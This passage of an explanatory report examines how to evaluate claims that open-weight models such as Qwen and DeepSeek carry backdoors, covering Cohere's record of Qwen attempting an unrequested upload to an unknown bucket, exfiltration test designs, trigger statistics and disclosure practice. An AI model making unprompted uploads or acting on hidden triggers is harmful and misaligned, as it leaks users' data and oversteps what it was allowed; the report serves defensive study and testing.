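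Bot Mutiny reports that one initially sceptical person examined Cohere's records and found what they considered strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses. They found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately concealing its intent. The evaluation company Vals AI separately found related behaviour in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, but no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data.

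The attempted upload is therefore more likely to be left over from training than a deliberate backdoor, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. Someone who wanted deniability might choose a rare effect, as could also be the case with the weaker code that CrowdStrike obtained from DeepSeek-R1. An upload that happens once in 100,000 actions would be useless against a chosen company, but it could still collect some data across millions of users. A deliberate backdoor would seem more likely if the model began sending real files, or if it attempted uploads much more often on machines that held valuable data.

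Alibaba is best placed to settle the matter. It could search its training environments for the bucket's name and similar test strings, and check whether anyone had ever owned the bucket. It could also publish checkpoints from before and after agent training. If the behaviour appeared only after training in environments with similar uploads, the case that it was residue from training would be much stronger. Alibaba did not answer The Register's request for comment, and VentureBeat had received no response when it published its story. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* says the company was not immediately available outside business hours.

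Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", in competition with free models such as Qwen. Its post promotes those products. Cohere also asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI apply to models running on government computers. Another co-founder, Nick Frosst, said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", a broad claim based largely on one spontaneous attempt by one model.

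This interest is a good reason to look closely at Cohere's choice of experiments and the lack of comparisons with other companies' models, but a weaker reason to doubt the recorded attempt. Cohere released the material needed to check the attempt and did not claim to have proved intent.

An accidental habit could also become dangerous without Alibaba's involvement. Le Recul points out that someone else could claim the missing bucket's name and set the bucket to accept files from anyone. It would then receive any files that copies of the model sent to that address. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. Some derivatives of this model may have inherited the habit, while further training may have weakened it in others.

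### Testing whether a self-hosted agent sends data out

Users of Ox Alpha could not see what happened to their prompts on its maker's servers. A company that runs an agent on its own machines can observe everything that leaves them, and does not need to know why the model wrote a command to discover what the command did. A test has six steps:

1. Put the agent on an isolated computer whose only network connection leads to a second computer, the gateway, which the tester controls.
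2. Record every command the agent program runs, along with the task and the model output that led to it.
3. Record all traffic at the gateway, including DNS lookups. A program can hide data in the name it asks to look up, so a lookup can leak a password even if no connection follows.
4. Plant marked data, such as a false password file, a false customer list and false cloud keys, each containing a string that exists nowhere else.
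5. Give the agent ordinary tasks, including many that need no network. In some runs the gateway refuses all connections, and in others it imitates the internet and reports that uploads have succeeded.
6. Search the recorded traffic for the marks, including compressed and encoded versions of them.

Much traffic is encrypted, so the agent's computer needs a certificate that lets the gateway decrypt what passes through it. Some programs reject such certificates, in which case the tester can see where the data went and how much was sent, but not its content.

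Cohere's evidence doesn't show what the model would have done if the server had accepted the test string, because the sandbox blocked the first request. The model might have returned to the detection rule or uploaded a file from the machine. With the imitation internet, a tester can have the gateway accept the string and report success, then watch the model's next command without letting anything reach the real internet. Putting false cloud keys at the address from the prefilling tests would likewise show whether the model uses the keys after requesting them.

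The tester also needs two controls. Many agent programs contact their makers to report usage or check for updates, so some traffic may be unrelated to the model. Running the program without a task reveals most of this background traffic. Running the same tasks with a different model shows whether the prompts encourage network commands.

Wes recommends assessing initiation, destination, transmission and intent separately. A network log can document the first three. The table shows how a tester might record four hypothetical runs.

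| Run | Initiation | Destination | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task asked for a software package | A known package site | Request allowed, no marked data |
| 2 | The agent program, before any task | The program maker's server | Usage statistics sent |
| 3 | The model, without being asked | An unknown storage bucket | Test string, blocked |
| 4 | The model, without being asked | An unknown storage bucket | False password file, accepted by the imitation server |

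A log that recorded only successful transfers to outside servers would list the first two runs and omit the others. If it recorded only unfamiliar destinations, it would not distinguish the third run from the much more serious fourth. Cohere's incident resembles the third. Check Point's replays help fill in the destination column but not the initiation column, because the tester supplied the start of the action.

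None of the columns records intent. Even the fourth run could result from a habit learned in practice environments that contained only fake passwords. The company would still have to treat it as a leak, because a real password would have left the company in the same way.

A test of practical size can easily miss behaviour as rare as Cohere's, so the company should also block outgoing connections when the agent does real work. The agent doesn't need internet access to write a detection rule. For tasks that do need it, the company can allow connections only to a short list of destinations. Wes suggests taking one agent that works offline, removing any network permission it does not need and confirming that it can still do its job. The log should also keep refused requests, because they are the only sign that the model is still attempting to connect.

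A list of approved destinations reduces the risk but does not remove it. An agent allowed to publish code to a shared repository could put a password in that code, and every connection would look normal. Searching for marked data can catch this during a test if the marks appear in the published files. Blocking the agent's own connections also does not restrict the programs it writes. If a developer copies one of its scripts to a server with full internet access, an upload command in the script will run outside the sandbox.

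## What the cases show about the evidence a backdoor claim needs

A log of outgoing traffic can show that an agent tried to upload a file, but not that anyone trained the model to do it. The table shows how much the evidence established in each case so far. Its second column refers to the six questions about an unknown model: who made it, what it was derived from, who operates it, whether the copy is unaltered, what the model does, and whether someone meant it to do that.

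| Case | Questions answered | Main evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ox Alpha | Maker, lineage, operator | Token counts, error messages, Z.ai's announcement | Whether the published weights match the preview |
| Era Logic's files | Maker (the claim to Ox Alpha was false) | Z.ai's announcement, file sizes | What the files contained |
| False Privacy Filter | Maker (not OpenAI), behaviour, intent | The loader script | Who ran the repository |
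| Pangu | None of the disputed ones | A correlation of 0.927, Huawei's denial | Lineage |
| Anthropic's sleeper agents | Behaviour, intent | Prompts that differed only in the year, Anthropic's own account | Whether the same probe works on other people's backdoors |
| Jane Street's three large models | Intent for all, behaviour for one | Jane Street's announcement, comparison with DeepSeek-V3 | The other two triggers |
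| Models Microsoft altered for tests | Unaltered copy (no), behaviour, intent | Microsoft's own account | How many unfamiliar backdoors the same methods would find |
| Gaperon | Maker, behaviour, intent | The developers' account, activation patching | Whether harmful backdoors work in the same way |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Behaviour, in part | 30,250 requests to the published weights | Size of the effect, cause, intent |
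| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Behaviour, in part | The record of one run, replays | Frequency, cause, intent |

In every case where the intent is clear, people could read it in a written statement or in code. Researchers announced what they had planted. HiddenLayer could read the loader in the false Privacy Filter, and a script that prints fake training output while it fetches a password stealer has no innocent purpose. Nobody in these cases established intent from a model's weights and answers alone. CrowdStrike and Cohere had only those to work with, which is largely why people still disagree about what they found.

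### Six claims of increasing strength

Someone who says a model has a backdoor may have evidence for only part of that statement. The table divides the statement into six claims, ordered from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Claim | Evidence that suffices | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | A full record of one run, with the raw output and any network traffic | Another program did it, or the record is wrong |
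| The behaviour repeats | Several occurrences in fresh runs from the original prompt, with every run counted | A freak result, or a tester who reported only the successes |
| It depends on a trigger | A clear difference between inputs that are identical except for the trigger, confirmed on new runs | Chance, or a reaction to the topic or to odd text in general |
| The weights cause it | The behaviour follows the weights into other software and disappears when clean weights replace them | An altered template or tokenizer, a hidden system prompt, a filter, the agent program |
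| Someone placed it deliberately | Training data, code or messages that show the purpose, or a trigger and payload too specific to arise by accident | A side effect of training, memorised text, a bias |
| A named party placed it | Signed checkpoints from before and after the change, and proof of who held the weights in between | An inherited backdoor, poisoned public data, an intruder, a later repackager |

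Cohere's record shows that Qwen attempted an upload, but not that the behaviour repeats, because the one rerun of the prompt did not reproduce it and the later experiments began partway through a command. CrowdStrike ran many repeated tests on the published weights, without DeepSeek's own software. Its evidence for the trigger is weaker, because the best-matched comparison for Tibet gave a difference that chance could easily produce, and an outside attempt to reproduce the finding failed.

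A May 2026 test by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, each model built an internal administration console, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency. Code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had about 130% more vulnerabilities when it was written for the agency. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases, while Claude's code for the agency was more secure. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the exception among the Chinese models and had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five.

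Booz Allen says that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. An ordinary explanation to check first is that a console for a government agency may have more features than one with no specified customer, and a longer program has more room for mistakes. A tester could check this by counting vulnerabilities per thousand lines and adding a Brazilian ministry or a large bank as the customer. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports a more closely matched comparison, in which Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. That difference is much smaller than 130%, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

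Booz Allen's results don't support CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training weakened R1's code as a side effect, though four models are too few to reject it. If this side effect were general, the models that refuse the most political requests should also show the largest increases in vulnerabilities. MiniMax M2.5 refused 80% of the politically sensitive tasks, but its increase was smaller than that of Qwen3-Coder, which refused 54%. Kimi K2.5 refused 32% and showed no increase, while DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% but showed one.

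A trigger can also be a situation rather than a phrase. *AI Integrity*, from the US think tank IAPS, ranks planted behaviours by how hard they are to detect, from systematic political bias, which it rates as relatively easy, through simple trigger phrases to sophisticated secret loyalties. To show that a loyalty depends on the situation, a tester needs many pairs of scenarios, each pair meant to differ only in whose interests are at stake. One pair isn't enough, because its two scenarios will also differ in small details that can change a model's answer.

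A tester can find out whether the weights are responsible by running the suspect weights and the base model's weights, each with the suspect package's software and with a clean installation. If the payload appears only with the suspect weights, whichever software runs them, the cause is in the weights. If it appears only with the suspect package's software, the package still has a backdoor, but suspicion falls on whoever wrote the template or loader. In Anzen Research's audit of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, the setup affected the results. Measures of misalignment and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations, and some refusal and knowledge scores partly reflected the hosting provider's behaviour.

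Showing that someone placed a backdoor deliberately is much harder. Microsoft notes that benign failures in a model's production, as well as malicious ones, can cause behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The best evidence is the training data, which an outside auditor rarely has. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* treats this lack of data as normal, but assumes that the auditor knows what the attacker wanted to achieve. Without the data, an auditor has to argue from how specific the behaviour is. If a model calculates the next step of the Game of Life only when a certain grid is the only thing in the prompt, someone almost certainly trained it to do so deliberately. A model that writes somewhat worse code when a prompt mentions any of several political subjects could easily have learned to do so by accident. Even a deliberate trigger may be harmless, since some makers insert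 one to recognise their own models later.

Identifying who planted a backdoor requires a history of the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for one participant to add a backdoor and harder to decide who is accountable. Signed checkpoints help to narrow the search. Suppose there are nine, of which the first is clean and the last responds to a known trigger. Testing the middle checkpoint halves the search, and repeating this finds the stage at which the backdoor entered in three tests, provided that it stayed in afterwards. The tester then knows who held the weights at that stage. But if the holder trained the model on public text, an outsider could have planted poisoned examples in that text.

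### What others need to repeat a test

A test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is a useful example to follow, although it measured abilities and safeguards. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users, and it used Z.ai's recommended settings. To check its setup for errors, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

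CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without it. A change of that size might matter little in a ranking of models, but it could create or hide an effect like the one CrowdStrike reported, which was about eight percentage points.

Someone who claims to have found a backdoor should therefore publish:

- the hash of every file in the package, since a product name can refer to more than one checkpoint;
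- the versions of the software that ran the model, the numerical precision and the type of chip;
- the chat template and system prompt exactly as the model received them, since a maker may replace the template after release, as Z.ai did;
- the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token;
- the full trace of each run, with the input tokens, the reasoning, the answer, any tool calls and what the tools returned;
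- the number of all runs, including refusals, crashes and failures, and every candidate trigger tried;
- the rule for deciding whether an answer contains the payload, which the tester should fix before scoring the answers;
- results for clean models, namely the base model, a harmless fine-tune of the same base, and models from other makers;
- results for matched inputs, in which a neutral phrase of similar length and oddness replaces the trigger;
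- a rerun by somebody independent, who starts from the public files and not from the first tester's computer.

Testers can already meet much of this standard. Anzen Research published all the logs and configurations from its audit, and Cohere released its raw tokens and a script. If a record contains sensitive data, the tester can replace real passwords with marked fake ones and repeat the run before publishing.

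An independent rerun with the same prompts and settings checks whether the original tester reported the results correctly, while one with new prompts about the same subject checks whether the finding holds outside the original test. New prompts matter more for CrowdStrike's result because its importance depends on what happens to customers who write their own prompts.

### Testing a candidate trigger against chance

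Suppose a tester searches for a trigger by trying 1,000 strings. For each string, the tester does 200 runs with the string and 200 control runs with a neutral phrase in its place. With the best string, the payload appears in 40 of the 200 triggered runs (20%) and 4 of the 200 controls (2%).

If the string made no difference, the 44 payloads would fall at random among the 400 runs. The probability that at least 40 of them would fall among the triggered runs is

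p = Σ C(200, k) × C(200, 44 − k) / C(400, 44), summed from k = 40 to 44,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The result is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or one in 700 million.

That would be the right figure if the tester had tried only one string. Trying 1,000 gives chance 1,000 opportunities to produce an impressive result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests:

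1,000 × 1.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or about one in 700,000.

Chance is still a very poor explanation, but the correction has to cover everything the tester tried. If the tester ran the 1,000 strings under three system prompts, that makes 3,000 tests. Kruger's mistaken solutions to Jane Street's puzzle came after thousands of test prompts, many chosen in response to earlier results. In such a search, it is hard even to count the tests.

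Confirming the result on fresh runs avoids this difficulty. The tester fixes the string and the definition of the payload, then does another 200 triggered runs and 200 controls with new prompts. Suppose the payload appears 37 times with the string and 3 times without it. The p-value is about 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, and it needs no correction because the tester chose the string before making these runs. The new rate of 18.5% is also a fairer estimate than the original 20%, since the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. CAISI takes a similar precaution when it tests whether attackers can hijack an agent, picking the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measuring that attack's success on another.

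Now suppose the best string gave 12 payloads in 200 triggered runs and 4 in 200 controls. The payload is still three times as common with the string, but the same calculation, with 16 payloads in all, gives p = 0.035. Someone who had tested only this string might call the result significant at the usual 5% threshold. Among 1,000 strings with no effect, up to about 35 would give a result at least this unlikely. Multiplying 0.035 by 1,000 gives 35, which the tester reports as 1, the highest possible probability. With 4 payloads in the controls, a string would need at least 25 in its triggered runs to pass the corrected threshold.

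The weaker result doesn't rule out the string as a trigger either. If the true rates were 6% and 2%, a second batch of 200 runs of each kind would miss the difference about half the time. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the tester would expect about 60 payloads against 20 at those rates. If the string had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance only a few times in a million. If the new counts were 23 and 20 instead, the tester would have little reason to keep investigating the string.

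All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the 200 triggered runs were instead 20 prompts run ten times each, all 40 payloads could come from four prompts that produced one every time. Almost any change of wording can switch a model's answer to a particular prompt, and the ten runs would mostly repeat the same switch. The evidence would then be closer to four prompts that all changed toward the payload, which happens by chance one time in 16. Using 200 different prompts avoids this problem.

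The tester should also try this string on the base model, as with any string that a scanner flags. If the payload rate rises from 2% to 20% there too, the string may be a jailbreak that works on many models, or the base model may already have the backdoor. If the rate stays near 2% in both the base model and a harmless fine-tune of it, something specific to the suspect model is causing the increase.

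### What official evaluators have tested

CAISI's mandate includes assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, according to NIST, but its published tests of Chinese open-weight models have mostly covered other subjects. NIST says the September 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on backdoors. A joint test with the UK AI Security Institute measured how well Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network. NIST reports that the model took over the network completely in one of ten attempts.

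The hijacking tests come closest to testing for a backdoor. CAISI puts malicious instructions into an agent's emails, calendar entries and documents and counts how often the agent obeys them. GLM-5.2 never obeyed the public attacks. But the attacker in these tests controls only what the model reads, so a model could resist every such attack and still respond to a phrase its maker had trained into it.

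The UK institute has done more research on backdoors themselves. In October 2025, UK AISI described joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than previously believed. In December 2025, it published an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. These studies help show what detectors can do, but neither reports whether any particular public model has a backdoor.

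The US government also has experience testing detectors. The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues lists staff from NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and other institutions as the test and evaluation teams. Governments may know more than they publish. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China issued a joint report, with a classified annex, on Chinese models.

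More testing of open-weight models may follow. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* describes NIST's search for companies that can run such models for CAISI. But *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) notes that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves them out.

An article in Just Security proposes that the government and American developers write a standard for trustworthy models, and lists backdoors among the things they can measure. Testers can check for a backdoor whose trigger they know, but a clean scan can't rule out an unknown one. A standard could still require things that testers can verify, such as signed checkpoints, a list of the scans performed and the scans' error rates on planted backdoors.

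A report on backdoors could use almost the same careful wording that accompanied CAISI's search of old test records for models that had cheated. People reviewed each successful case CAISI reported. NIST warned that the search could have missed others, and that its figures reflect what the current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

### Restricting a model without accusing its maker

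A demanding standard of proof can leave real backdoors unproven. Planting a backdoor can cost less than $100, as Digital Trends reported, whereas proving that a named company planted one may require records that only the company has. An attacker who knew the standard could also try to keep the evidence from meeting it by choosing a payload that is rare or looks like a common programming mistake. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* stated that officials' fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models had "never been established with any solid evidence". That may be because there are no such backdoors, or because current methods would rarely find them.

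This objection is a good reason not to make every precaution wait for proof. It is a weaker reason to accept poor evidence for an accusation, because the two decisions have different costs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will leak data, that a leak would cost $5 million, and that keeping the model off the internet would prevent it at a cost of $20,000. The expected loss without the restriction is

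0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000,

so the restriction is worthwhile, and would be at any probability above 0.4%. If the company publicly accused the maker on the same evidence, it would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

DoorDash, the American food delivery company, takes such precautions with the several families of Chinese models it uses. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Congress that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. These measures don't depend on who made the model or what they intended, so they would be just as useful with an American model that had picked up dangerous behavior in training.

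Limiting a model's permissions doesn't make the code it writes safe to install elsewhere, so a company also needs to review the code, whichever model wrote it. If the harmful output is bad advice, someone has to check that advice.

Replacing a model altogether costs more. According to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access to both as a service. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two committees' chairmen nevertheless want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, but Uren objects that this is probably true of any AI system. A government ban is not evidence that a particular model has a backdoor,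 and citing it as evidence in a later accusation would be circular.

### Whom to tell and when to publish the trigger

A person who finds suspicious behaviour in a model may not know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted reports only about their own systems. Only three of the reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared information with other organisations. Most recorded a model's name but not its version or how the user had accessed it, although developers said they needed both to fix a problem. For a downloaded model, the file hashes would identify the version.

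Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system intended to reduce this work. Each report has six required fields and can go to several developers, security agencies and databases. The system accepts any flaw, following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others that defines flaws broadly enough to include unintended faults that have not yet harmed anyone. The report includes a question about whether a malicious person could exploit the flaw, but none about whether a malicious person put it there. Cohere could have filed such a report about Qwen on the day of the attempted upload without taking a position on Alibaba's motives.

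The system does not yet cover flaws that spread through a supply chain, for instance when people fine-tune a faulty model and publish the result. Longpre and colleagues leave these flaws for future work. The gap matters for open-weight models because a backdoor in a popular base model would spread this way.

If the maker is unknown, the site that hosts the files is the best first contact. It can add a warning or remove the files, and it may have records of the account that uploaded them. For a stealth model, the marketplace presumably knows who the provider is even if users do not. If the finder can identify the base model, its maker can test whether the fault was already there. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates responses to security flaws, accepts reports about any system and allows anonymity. People who publish compressed or modified copies also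 need to know, because their copies stay online when the original is removed.

When the maker is a suspect, the finder should give an independent tester copies of the files, their hashes and the full traces before contacting anyone connected with the model. Others could then still examine the case if a guilty maker, once warned, deleted a repository or emptied a storage bucket.

Deciding when to publish the trigger is harder. With ordinary software, the finder usually keeps a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. Nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model, so users of unrepaired copies would be unable to protect themselves if the trigger stayed secret. Publishing it would let them filter it out, which worked well in Khilar's experiments, but would also let anyone use the backdoor against people who hadn't heard about it.

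When to publish a trigger depends largely on who can supply it. In CrowdStrike's case, the words come from the customer's own description of a project, so publishing them helps users and gives an attacker very little. A secret phrase that makes an agent send out passwords is more dangerous to publish, because an attacker could put it on a web page and wait for agents to read it. In that case, the finder should first tell the hosting site and the largest known users, allow a fixed time for them to replace the model or filter its input, and then publish. If attackers are already exploiting the backdoor, they know the trigger, so there is much less reason to wait.

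In the meantime, the finder can publish the hashes of the affected files, a description of the payload and a cryptographic commitment to the trigger. To make the commitment, the finder joins the trigger to a long random string and publishes the hash of the result. Revealing both later proves that the finder knew the trigger when the hash was published. Without the random string, others could find a short trigger by hashing every candidate. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has only 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and a computer could hash them all within minutes.

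The first notice should claim no more than the evidence supports. A notice about Cohere's finding, for example, could leave out the word "backdoor" and identify the checkpoint, describe the attempted upload, state that a rerun of the same prompt was clean, and recommend blocking outgoing connections.
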